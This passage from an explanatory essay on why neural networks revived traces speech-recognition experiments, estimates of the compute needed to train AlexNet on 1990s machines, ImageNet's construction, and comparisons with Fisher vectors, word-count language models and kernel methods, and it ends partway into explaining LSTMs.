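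Hardware limits partly justified the assumption. Connecting the 8,000 hidden units of 1998 to 9,304 outputs would have taken 74 million weights, about 30 times as many as the whole network had, and at the same speed the 21-day run would have lasted nearly two years. But a smaller version was feasible. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a review by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes a successful voice-search system with only 761 states. A hidden layer of 2,000 units with that many outputs would have had about 2 million weights, fewer than the 8,000-unit network had.

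The review calls context-dependent states crucial and clearly better than one state per sound. One reason is that each label carries more information. A choice among 9,304 categories can convey up to 13 bits, compared with less than 6 for 54 categories. An existing recogniser supplies the extra information, so it requires no human labelling.

Seide and colleagues also measured how much each part of their system contributed. All the networks in this table used the 9,304 states and had about 45 million weights before the last step.

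| Acoustic model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, one slice at a time | 26.0% |
| One hidden layer, 11 slices at a time | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers, 11 slices at a time | 17.1% |
| The same, with improved labels | 16.4% |
| The same, with about two thirds of the weights removed | 16.1% |

The network in the third row is closest to a scaled-up version of the 1998 design. Like that design, it has one hidden layer and a window of neighbouring slices, but it has 18 times as many weights, nearly all of them leading to the additional outputs. It beat the Gaussian mixture by only 1.2 percentage points. Widening the hidden layer to about 16,000 units lowered the error by another 0.3 points, while arranging the same number of weights in seven layers instead lowered it by 5.3.

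On a separate test set, the full system's error rate was 18.5%, compared with 27.4% for the Gaussian mixture. Both were trained on the same 309 hours of speech, so the network's lower error rate did not come from more training data.

### Depth and width at a fixed number of weights

Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014), in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, tested depth more thoroughly using about 2,100 hours of telephone speech. They varied the number of hidden layers and adjusted their width to keep the total number of weights constant. These are the word error rates on their main test set, where a Gaussian mixture model got 26.9%.

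| Weights | 1 hidden layer | 3 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers | 7 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 25.8% | 21.4% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| 100 million | 24.6% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 200 million | 24.3% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 400 million | not tested | not tested | 19.1% | not tested |

A network with three hidden layers and 36 million weights did better than one with a single hidden layer and 200 million. On a second test set, all the networks with one hidden layer did worse than the Gaussian mixture, which had an error rate of 39.5%, while those with three or more did better. Adding layers stopped helping at about five. Adding weights continued to help, but less and less. Going from 36 million to 400 million weights in a five-layer network lowered the error rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

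With only 300 hours of speech, larger networks helped even less. Increasing the network from 36 million to 200 million weights reduced the error on a sample of the training speech from 17.5% to 11.6%, but reduced the error on the test set only from 21.2% to 20.9%. A laboratory with more compute but the same 300 hours would have gained very little from a larger network.

Changing one training setting, momentum, reduced error about as much as the whole increase in network size. Most earlier speech networks trained with momentum carried 90% of each step into the next. When Maas and colleagues raised this to 99% in a network with 36 million weights, the error fell from 22.8% to 20.6%. The change required no additional arithmetic, but they found it by training and comparing several large networks.

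These experiments all used networks far larger than those of the 1990s, so they do not show how much depth would have helped a network with 2.5 million weights. Hinton and colleagues report that several hidden layers always worked better than one on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, so the benefit of depth does not seem to require a large training set.

### Random starting weights

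The first successful deep speech networks used pre-training, and many researchers believed at first that it was the reason for their success. Seide and colleagues compared pre-trained networks with networks that started from random weights. The random start was nearly 2 percentage points worse with two or three hidden layers, but the difference was only 0.3 points with seven. They suggest that pre-training became less useful in deeper networks because it relies on approximations whose errors build up from layer to layer.

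This is surprising, because Glorot and Bengio's network with five logistic layers never learned from ordinary random weights, while the network of Seide and colleagues did learn with seven such layers. Hinton and colleagues say that random starts work much better than people had thought if the weights have the right scale, there is plenty of labelled data, and each adjustment uses a suitable number of examples. Meeting these conditions requires some knowledge about tuning, but no new kind of unit or learning algorithm.

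Pre-training was still useful when labelled speech was scarce. On TIMIT, it reduced the error rate of a six-layer network from 23.4% to 22.4%. On the voice-search task, doubling the 24 hours of speech used for pre-training raised the share of sentences recognised correctly only from 69.6% to 69.8%, but doubling the labelled speech as well raised it to 71.7%.

### How much of the improvement came from new ideas

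Maas and colleagues describe modern speech networks as "quite similar to long-standing neural network acoustic modeling approaches", but with more computing power, more training data and better training methods. They estimate that the modern networks typically had 10 to 100 times as many weights as the original hybrids. Nelson Morgan, who had worked on hybrids since the 1980s, also stressed continuity. In "Deep and Wide", he discussed the many-layered systems that speech researchers already had, and argued that the width of the layers mattered too.

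Larger networks and more training speech did improve the hybrid. In 1998, four times as many hidden units and nearly four times as much speech, along with better labels, removed 18% of the errors. But size and data alone would probably not have made the hybrid much better than Gaussian mixtures, since the very large networks with one hidden layer in 2011 and 2014 barely beat them or lost to them. The decisive lead came from depth and context-dependent states. Neither was new, since multilayer networks had been familiar since 1986 and the states came from Gaussian-mixture recognisers, but researchers had not known that the two would work in a hybrid. Hinton and colleagues also credit neighbouring slices for much of the gain over Gaussian mixtures, but the hybrids of the 1990s already used them.

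A lack of labelled speech does not explain why the hybrid performed poorly in 1998. The voice-search system trained on 24 hours of speech, a sixth of what the 1998 group had, and recognised 69.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 63.8% for a Gaussian mixture. IBM's network, trained on 50 hours of broadcast news from collections dated 1996 and 1997, had an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 18.8% for a highly developed Gaussian mixture system.

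The IBM network was small enough that it could have been trained on the 1998 hardware. It had six hidden layers of 1,024 units and 2,220 outputs, which come to about 8 million weights. With 50 hours of speech, one pass would have taken less than twice as much arithmetic as one pass of the 21-day run. At the same speed and with the same number of passes, training would have taken five or six weeks, not counting pre-training and a final stage that adjusted the network to whole sentences.

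However, the network's lead was small, and its input had already been improved over years of work on Gaussian mixtures. Its designers could also draw on earlier experiments on TIMIT, in which researchers had tried networks with one to eight hidden layers, four widths and six window sizes, and used the best ones as a starting point for larger tasks. A group that needed five weeks for each large run could have completed about ten in a year, and in 1998 it would have had little reason to use them for deep networks.

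## Could it have been done earlier? Estimates of the computers and data available

The hardware used for the 1998 broadcast-news recogniser could have trained one of the successful speech networks of about 2012 in five or six weeks. AlexNet required much more arithmetic, but its designers described it in enough detail for anyone to count the operations and estimate how long earlier computers would have taken to train it.

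### Counting AlexNet's operations

To produce each output value, a convolutional layer performs one multiplication and one addition for every weight in the filter. AlexNet's second layer produces 186,624 values with filters of 1,200 weights (5 by 5 positions in 48 channels), so it performs 224 million multiply-adds per image. The layer sizes in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* give the following totals.

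| Layers | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 105 million |
| Second convolutional layer | 224 million |
| Third to fifth convolutional layers | 336 million |
| Three fully connected layers | 59 million |
| **Total** | **724 million** |

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI systems, shows how to turn such a count into a total for training. A multiply-add is two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because for each weight the program computes a gradient and also passes the error signal down to the layer below. The two passes together therefore cost three times the forward pass. With 1.2 million images and roughly 90 passes through them, the total is

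0.724 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The factor of three is slightly too high, since the first layer has no layer below it, but this changes the total by only 5%.

Spread over five and a half days, the total comes to about 10¹² operations a second, or 31% of the combined peak speed of the two graphics cards. OpenAI also estimated the total from the cards' peak speed, assuming that training used a third of it, and got 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives 6.5 × 10¹⁷ because it counts a version that is not split between two cards and so has more connections. The total is probably right to within a factor of two.

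The winning entry, which averaged seven networks, took more than five times as much, but a single network would have won too.

### The same count on older machines

The table divides 4.7 × 10¹⁷ by the speeds of several other machines.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time for AlexNet's operations |
|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580 graphics cards, 2012 | 10¹² | 5.5 days |
| One four-core processor, about 2012 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 months |
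| Bunyip, a cluster of PC processors, 2000 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 33 days |
| ASCI Red, 1997, at its benchmark speed | 1.3 × 10¹² | 4 days |
| ASCI Red, at a more cautious estimate | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 16 days |
| A workstation of the mid-1990s | 10⁸ | 150 years |

ASCI Red was the fastest computer in the world in 1997. Its entry in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, *ASCI Red*, gives a peak speed of 1.83 trillion operations a second and a benchmark speed of 1.34 trillion. Ordinary programs often ran much more slowly. Intel engineers Henry, Fay and colleagues (1998) report in *The Performance of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* that each processor had a theoretical peak of 200 million operations a second but managed only 4 or 5 million when it multiplied long lists of numbers from main memory. Such a machine is better suited to neural networks, which rely on matrix multiplication, because this uses each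 number many times once the processor has fetched it. The cautious estimate of a third of a trillion operations a second is 18% of the peak, close to the 17% that OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors.

The workstation in the last row runs at half the peak speed of one of ASCI Red's processors. The four-core processor runs at 17% of the peak speed that Dive into Deep Learning gives for a chip from AlexNet's time. So even in 2012, graphics cards saved months of waiting.

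The speed of the Bunyip cluster is the most useful figure because researchers measured it while training a neural network. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019) describes this work from 2000. Bunyip cost $150,913. At the same price per operation, a cluster as fast as AlexNet's two graphics cards would have cost about $900,000.

ASCI Red cost $55 million. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*, it had 9,072 processors and nearly 600 billion bytes of memory, and covered about 1,600 square feet. The US government bought it to simulate ageing nuclear weapons after giving up underground tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE's "Ultra" Computer Reaches 1 Trillion Operations Per Second Milestone* (1996) also lists civilian uses, including drug research, storm tracking and car-crash simulation,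 but not AI. One early job, a simulation of a comet hitting the ocean, ran for 48 hours on 1,500 processors. At the cautious speed estimate, training AlexNet once would have taken about 50 times as much processor time as that simulation.

One run would not have been enough, because AlexNet's team trained many versions to find out which features helped. Exclusive use of ASCI Red would have allowed about 22 full runs in a year, at 16 days each, compared with 66 on two graphics cards that a university group could buy. A machine that could do the arithmetic existed by 1997, but neural-network researchers could not get enough time on one to develop such a network.

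OpenAI estimates that the compute used to produce prominent AI results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly as fast as chips improved. Researchers mostly used what their usual budgets would buy, although much larger machines existed.

### Memory and communication

These estimates assume that all the processors could work at once, which would have been hard to arrange. Each of ASCI Red's 4,536 compute nodes had 128 megabytes of memory. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and training also stores a gradient and a momentum value for each weight, so programmers would have had to divide the network among several nodes. To use every node, they would also have had to divide the work on each image among about 35 nodes, because AlexNet adjusted its weights after every 128 images.

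Communication would have been a worse problem on Bunyip. Its processors took 4.9 seconds to combine 6.6 megabytes of gradients. AlexNet has about 36 times as many gradients, and if the time grew in proportion, communication for its roughly 840,000 updates would have taken almost five years. Updating after every 6,700 images would have reduced this to about a month. But OpenAI dates the use of huge batches to 2016 and 2017, so a group in 2000 would have had to work out how to train well with them.

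A cluster in 2000 could thus have performed enough operations, but researchers would probably have needed another idea to make use of it. A GPU largely avoids this problem because its processing units are on one chip and share the same memory.

### Early attempts with parallel machines and GPUs

Some people tried to train neural networks on the Connection Machine, a 1980s computer designed by Danny Hillis that had many processors working in parallel. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, recorded in 2016, Hillis recalls that it was "thousands of times too slow" for this, then puts the shortfall at "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". Customers wanted the machine for other work, such as looking for oil and designing aircraft. A computer a thousand times slower than AlexNet's two graphics cards would have needed 15 years to train the network.

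The special-purpose machine that trained the 1998 speech network made about 10¹⁵ weight updates in 21 days. At roughly six operations per update, training AlexNet on it would have taken four and a half years.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that dedicated hardware for machine learning usually "ends up in disaster". It was expensive and unreliable, came with poor software and became obsolete within a few years. Other researchers also could not use the results without buying the same hardware. One of the three had seen or joined several projects to build such hardware. They recommended graphics cards, which cost $200 to $500. Manufacturers regularly released faster cards that ran the same programs.

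KubeDojo's *The Graphics Hack* credits Oh and Jung with running a neural network on a graphics card slightly earlier, in 2004. At that time programmers had to write arithmetic as drawing operations. Steinkraus and colleagues stored numbers as the colour values of pixels and had the card draw a rectangle whose colours were the results. Because the card calculated each pixel separately, adding up a row of numbers took a series of further drawing steps.

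With 1,000 hidden units, their network trained 3.3 times as fast on the card as with a basic program on an ordinary processor. However, Intel's optimised mathematics library made the processor 2.2 times as fast, so the card was then only about 1.5 times as fast as the processor. A rival card was seven times as fast as the basic program, but it used less precise numbers and the trained network made about twice as many errors.

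Chellapilla, Puri and Simard found much the same for convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). A graphics card made the networks 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. Rewriting convolution as matrix multiplication and using an optimised library made them 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast without new hardware. Laboratories in the 1990s could have benefited from the same rewriting, though it needs some extra memory.

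Graphics cards became much faster than ordinary processors for this work once Nvidia's CUDA made these drawing tricks unnecessary. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) used a card with 240 cores for the layer-by-layer pre-training of 2006. The card was up to about 70 times as fast as a two-core processor, and it cut the training time of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. It was only about 10 times as fast when each unit was connected to just a small patch of the image, because it handled small matrices less efficiently. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported a roughly hundredfold speedup for convolutional networks.

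A university group could therefore have trained something like AlexNet on GPUs from about 2009, though not easily. The card that Raina and colleagues used had 1 gigabyte of memory, while AlexNet filled two cards with 3 gigabytes each.

### When someone could have built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li's team released ImageNet in 2009 too. They started from the word database WordNet and dropped verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories. They found candidate photographs through Google's image search, and workers on Mechanical Turk checked whether each one matched its category. Understanding AI reports that the team paid three people to look at each of the 14 million images in the final collection.

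Li's team could not have followed this procedure before 2005, when Amazon launched Mechanical Turk. The other tools were older. WordNet dates from the 1980s, and Google opened its image search in 2001. But AlexNet trained on only 1.2 million of the images, and a determined group could have labelled that many without Mechanical Turk. Li had collected an earlier set, Caltech 101, in the same way and had checked its 9,000 images alone in a few months. If a few months means three, 1.2 million images would take one person about 33 years, or 30 people a little over a year. The estimate that students would need 18 years to label all 14 million images in ImageNet gives a similar figure, about a year and a half for 1.2 million.

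A well-funded project could therefore have produced a dataset large enough for AlexNet by about 2003. Before image search existed, the project would also have had to find the photographs, which would have been hugely expensive according to Understanding AI. Storage would not have ruled out such a dataset, since the training images take up about 236 gigabytes uncompressed at AlexNet's resolution, and *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* lists a terabyte of disk space for each of ASCI Red's storage subsystems.

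The Bunyip project had enough compute to train on millions of examples but only 168,000 real images of printed Japanese characters, so the group expanded the set to 9 million by altering them. The network still had an error rate of 33%. The shortage of data would probably have mattered more with photographs, which vary more than printed characters, as Mishkin and colleagues' test with 200,000 images suggests.

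Few researchers saw a reason to pay for more computers or data. Fei-Fei Li recalled that before ImageNet, people "did not believe in data", and that a mentor told her in 2007 she had taken the idea too far.

### Modern methods on old computers

The estimates so far assume the ideas of 2012 were run on earlier machines. Later ideas would have required much less computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019, researchers could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with 44 times fewer operations, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That would have taken the mid-1990s workstation three and a half years, or 20 such workstations about two months if they could have shared the work perfectly. Bunyip could have done it in 18 hours.

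Whether the 1990s lacked compute therefore depends on which methods we assume researchers knew. An ordinary laboratory had far too little compute to match AlexNet's accuracy with the methods of 2012. With those of 2019, it would have been a large but conceivable project, if the laboratory had the images. However, researchers needed the GPUs of the 2010s to find the later methods.

Hobbyists have trained modern network designs on old computers, but only at very small sizes. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a transformer trained on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. The network has 1,216 weights and learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. On a PDP-11 from 1979, it reached perfect accuracy in about three and a half minutes, according to daily.dev's *Training a neural network on a vintage PDP-11 from 1979*. Similarly, hammer32's *MacMind* trained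 a transformer with the same number of weights on a 1989 Macintosh to reorder the items in a list.

Such runs show that a computer of the time could carry out every step of the method. They give little evidence about whether transformers would have been useful, since a few lines of ordinary code can reverse eight digits. BestHub's *Training a Transformer on a 1970s PDP‑11 Takes Only 5.5 Minutes* reports that the first version would have needed about 1,500 steps and six and a half hours. Using different step sizes for different parts of the network helped cut the number of steps to about 350, and the programmer also replaced floating-point numbers with simpler arithmetic.

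Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 digit network is better evidence, because its task had practical value and the workstation of the time could have run the modern methods.

### Knowing that the attempt was worth making

Counting operations gives the earliest date someone could have succeeded, but that may be well before anyone had a good reason to try. LeNet, LeCun's digit reader of the 1990s, performs about 417,000 multiply-adds per image in Dive into Deep Learning's version, and AlexNet performs about 1,700 times as many. Anyone who asked for weeks on ASCI Red in 1997 would have had to justify a jump of that size without results from networks in between. Reviewers would probably have been skeptical of the request. Even around 2012, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a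 vision system.

By then, Hinton's group had much better reasons to expect success. The speech networks it trained on GPUs in 2009 had worked better than it had expected. In 2010, Schmidhuber's group had shown that large plain networks could match specialised ones at recognising digits. ImageNet also offered a public contest with a score to beat. Each run took a week on two graphics cards, so Krizhevsky could try a large network without first persuading anyone outside the laboratory that it would work.

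## Other methods given the same data and computing power

If faster computers and larger datasets were enough to cause the revival, they should have revived other old methods too. Researchers gave several of these methods far more data or compute than before, so those methods form a rough comparison group for neural networks.

### The other entrants in the ImageNet contest

All the teams in the ImageNet contest received the same labelled images. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists eleven teams in 2010, the first year, with top-5 errors ranging from 28.2% to 78.7%. A large dataset did not make every method work. The winners that year used sparse coding, which describes each small patch of an image as a combination of a few standard patterns.

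By 2011 the best results came from Fisher vectors with linear classifiers. This method first summarises each patch of an image with measurements that researchers chose by hand, such as the directions of its edges. A mixture of bell-shaped curves, fitted to patches from many images, models what patches generally look like. An image's Fisher vector lists how far the centre and width of each curve would have to shift to fit that image's patches better. For each category, a linear classifier multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Only these weights are learned from the labels, whereas AlexNet learned all its layers from them.

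| Method | Contest images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, the 2010 winner | 2010 | 28.2% |
| Fisher vectors, 2011 | 2010 | 25.7% |
| AlexNet | 2010 | 17.0% |
| Fisher vectors, the best rival in 2012 | 2012 | 26.2% |
| AlexNet's team, averaging five networks | 2012 | 16.4% |

The second row comes from *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Sánchez and Perronnin, 2011). The last row leaves out the two networks trained on extra photographs, which brought the winning score down to 15.3%.

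All five of AlexNet's rivals in 2012 used Fisher vectors, and the best four had error rates between 26.2% and 29.6%. Their results were so similar that the method, rather than any one team's mistakes, probably limited their accuracy. According to ImageNet's published analysis, AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000 categories.

Fisher vectors improved with scale. A team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA entered two versions in 2012. The smaller used 64,000 numbers per image and had an error of 33.4%. The larger used about a million and had an error of 27.1%, though it also combined its measurements differently. Sánchez and Perronnin had found that longer vectors help more when the training set is larger. With one classifier for each of 1,000 categories, the larger version had about a billion weights, 17 times as many as AlexNet. The smaller version had about as many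 weights as AlexNet and made nearly twice as many errors as a single AlexNet. If each further 16-fold lengthening had cut the error by another 6.3 percentage points, Fisher vectors would have needed about 100 million numbers per image to reach 16.4%.

The contest set no limit on compute, and AlexNet probably used considerably more than its rivals. If the Xerox and INRIA team had updated all its billion weights for each of the 1.2 million images, one pass through the training set would have taken about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, almost the same as one pass of AlexNet's training. But AlexNet made about 90 passes, and a team training linear classifiers could skip much of the work. The University of Amsterdam, for example, used only 10% of the images that did not show the category in question. Some of AlexNet's lead may therefore be due to its extra compute. However, its rivals had no obvious way to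 get a similar improvement by making 90 passes, because more passes would not have changed the hand-chosen measurements their classifiers relied on.

We don't know how much better Fisher vectors could have become, because most researchers stopped trying to improve them. In 2013 the vast majority of the contest's entries used convolutional networks. The older approach lasted a little longer in the object-detection task, where programs had to find every object in a photograph. The 2013 winner of that task encoded hand-designed colour measurements and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results.

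### Simple methods trained on billions of words

Some simple language-processing methods kept improving for as long as researchers could supply more data. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", from the words around them. Any well-edited text already contains the correct choices, so nobody had to label the data by hand. They collected a billion words, about a thousand times as many as anyone had used for the task.

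They compared four learning methods, including the perceptron (a single-layer neural network) and naive Bayes, which treats each nearby word as independent evidence. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and was still rising at a billion words. Going from a million words to a billion reduced the error in choosing "then" or "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%, and in choosing "among" or "between" from 18.2% to 9.8%.

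The choice of method also seemed to matter less as the data grew. Banko and Brill measured how often one method was right when another was wrong. For the pair they compared, this fell from 26% with a million words of data to 16% with a billion. Letting several methods vote improved accuracy with small training sets but lowered it with the largest ones. Banko and Brill suggested putting more effort into building large labelled collections and less into comparing methods on small ones.

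Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher, has made a similar argument about face detection, where quite different algorithms worked once researchers had the data. In both cases the program only had to choose between a few answers, and simple features carried most of the information it needed. These cases are good evidence that data can matter more than the algorithm on some tasks. But recognising 1,000 kinds of object was much harder, and the choice of method made a large difference there.

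Word-count language models are a harder test. They estimate how likely a word is to come next by counting how often it followed the same few words in the training text. Many sequences never appear in the training text at all, so researchers developed elaborate formulas, known as smoothing, to estimate their probabilities. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained such models on up to 2 trillion tokens, using a very crude formula that they called Stupid Backoff:

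S(w | context) = count(context, w) / count(context), if the sequence occurs in the text

S(w | context) = 0.4 × S(w | context without its first word), if it does not

As the training text grew, this formula came close to the performance of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a much more careful method. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* had reported a similar trend in 2001. It combined many refinements of word-count models and found that they helped less with more training text. The refinements halved perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, with 100,000 words of training text but reduced it by only 41% with 284 million.

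Google used 2 trillion tokens, more than six times the roughly 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, a much more capable language model, in 2020. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) built a word-count model from 975 billion tokens, with more than 500 billion different sequences of up to five words. It improved machine translation by 0.5 to 1.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations, which was a small gain for so much text.

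The small gains are not surprising, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences, and even a trillion tokens can include only a tiny fraction of them. Counting "the cat sat on" also doesn't improve the estimate for "the dog sat on", whereas a neural network can represent similar words by similar numbers and apply what it has learned about one to the other. Counting takes only a few operations per word, and repeating it on the same text adds no information. Word-count models therefore show that a huge amount of data was not enough by itself, but they don't show how another method would have done with as much compute as a modern neural network, because they couldn't use that much.

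### Kernel methods on speech and images

Kernel methods, the family that includes most support vector machines, had the opposite problem, since the standard versions needed too much compute to train on large datasets. They classify a new example by its similarity to the training examples. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is close to one when x and y are nearly the same and close to zero when they are far apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Standard training uses a table of the similarities between all pairs of examples, so doubling the data quadruples the table. For the 7.5 million slices in a 20-hour collection of Cantonese telephone calls, it would take up about 225 terabytes.

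Rahimi and Recht found a way around this in 2007. They approximated the kernel with D random cosine functions:

K(x, y) ≈ (2/D) Σ cos(ωᵢ · x + bᵢ) cos(ωᵢ · y + bᵢ)

The program draws each ωᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. It computes D cosines for each example and trains a linear classifier on the results, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of examples. This is in effect a neural network with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output weights.

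*How to Scale Up Kernel Methods* (Lu, May and colleagues, 2014) compared this kernel approach with fully connected deep networks. On the Cantonese calls, the kernel method got 65.7% of characters wrong and the best deep network 66.3%. On similar calls in Bengali, the kernel method got 70.0% of words wrong and the deep network 69.5%. A kernel model with 25,000 cosines and a competitive deep network each took about five hours to train on one GPU, not counting the network's 12 hours of pre-training. The kernel method had far fewer settings to tune.

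The methods also did about equally well on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the kernel method's error was 42.2% with 4 million cosines and the deep network's was 43.3%. But Lu and colleagues left out convolutional networks, which they acknowledged could do much better. The small convolutional network ResNet-18 has an error below 7% on the same photographs, so the scaled-up kernel method had only matched a kind of neural network that was itself uncompetitive on images.

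May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues later improved the kernel method with three techniques in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (2017). They repeatedly replaced the least useful random cosines with new ones, put a narrow linear layer before the output, and used a better rule for when to stop training. They also used the last two on the deep networks. The table shows the lowest error rates on the development sets, the data they used to choose between models.

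| Speech collection | Kernel, without the techniques | Deep network, without them | Kernel, with them | Deep network, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 72.6% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 70.2% |
| Cantonese | 68.6% | 67.7% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| TIMIT | 19.8% | 18.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

On separate test recordings, including a fourth collection of broadcast news, the two methods were never more than half a percentage point apart, and each was ahead on two of the four collections.

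This is the best evidence that methods other than neural networks also gained from modern data and computing power. But the kernel method needed new ideas to catch up, namely the random cosines of 2007 and the later techniques. Two of those techniques also made it more like a neural network, because one used the labels to choose hidden units and the other added a second layer of trained weights. The training sets had at most 45 hours of speech, so the results do not show whether kernel methods would have kept up on thousands of hours.

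### Sutton, Brooks and Hooker on what wins

The best-known general account of such cases is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. It argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton says researchers usually work as if the available compute were fixed, so they build in human knowledge to get better results soon. But compute keeps getting cheaper, and methods based on search or learning eventually overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

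The ImageNet contest fits this account well, since a network that learned its own features beat Fisher vectors, which relied on measurements that people had designed. Word-count models fit it less well. They are general, learn from data and contain almost no knowledge of language, yet they improved only slowly with trillions of tokens. A general learning method must therefore also be able to turn more compute into better results.

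The argument that some methods make better use of data and computing power is circular if we recognise those methods only after they have won. However, researchers could have predicted some of the differences. The computation required by standard kernel methods grows with the square of the number of examples, and a second pass through the data does not improve a word-count model. Backpropagation requires the same computation per example whatever the size of the training set, and a researcher with more computing power can enlarge the network. In 1995, these facts would have been a reason to keep testing neural networks as computers improved, though they would not have shown that neural networks would win.

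The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that convolution builds in human knowledge about images, and he thinks learning the same thing from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also argues that people who label millions of images or design a network for a particular task are still putting their intelligence into the system, so a fair comparison should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

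Human labelling does not explain AlexNet's lead, since its rivals used the same labels. But Brooks is right that convolution mattered. Plain networks, which build in less knowledge than AlexNet, did worse on ImageNet even with ten times as many training images. Fisher vectors, which build in more, also did worse. At the scale of 2012, an intermediate amount of built-in knowledge worked best. Vision transformers, which build in less knowledge than convolutional networks, later matched them on enormous datasets. This suggests that the best amount of built-in knowledge falls as data and compute grow. That is close to Sutton's view, although he accepts convolution as one of the few built-in notions that modern networks keep.

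The computer scientist Sara Hooker gave a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its competitors. Neural networks are a central example, since chips that were good at multiplying large matrices arrived decades after the idea did. Capsule networks, which Hinton helped develop, may have been held back by the same problem. They use small groups of units to represent the parts of an object and their positions. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that the unusual calculations in capsule networks ran slowly on GPUs because the standard software had no fast routines for them. This made it hard to find out whether capsule networks would work well at a larger scale, so their lack of success is weak evidence against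 the idea.

Hooker's argument better explains why neural networks did badly before GPUs than why they beat these rivals. Like neural networks, the random-cosine method consists mostly of matrix multiplication, and Lu and colleagues trained it about as fast as a deep network on the same GPU. It still did far worse than convolutional networks on photographs. Word-count models also had suitable hardware, since Google could spread the counts over many machines.

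Sutton and Hooker have since questioned whether today's language models will keep improving through scale. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that these models use massive compute but also depend on human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. In the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and performance has become less predictable, and notes that newer small models often outperform much larger old ones. In the 2012 contest, AlexNet likewise beat a rival with 17 times as many weights. Better methods can make up for size, but they may also improve further when researchers scale them up, as convolutional networks did after 2012.

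Faster computers and larger datasets helped some existing methods much more than others, and the revival could not have happened without a method that could use them well. That method did not have to be new. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation were more than 20 years old when they beat Fisher vectors, which researchers had developed only a few years earlier.

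## Recurrent networks for language after 2012

Once researchers had GPUs and large datasets, they revived another old design, the recurrent network, for language. They mainly used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. By 2016 the LSTM had overtaken the best older translation methods, much as the convolutional network had overtaken Fisher vectors. In 2017, however, a new design did better still with less compute.

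### How an LSTM works

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the words so far. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, give the standard form as

hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is a list of numbers that represents the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word, σ is the logistic function, and W and U are tables of weights that stay the same for every word.

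Backpropagation runs from the last word back to the first, so a 50-word sentence behaves like a network with 50 layers. The training signal tends to fade on the way, so the network hardly learns how an early word should affect a late one.

The LSTM adds a second list of numbers, the cell state c, which it updates by addition:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

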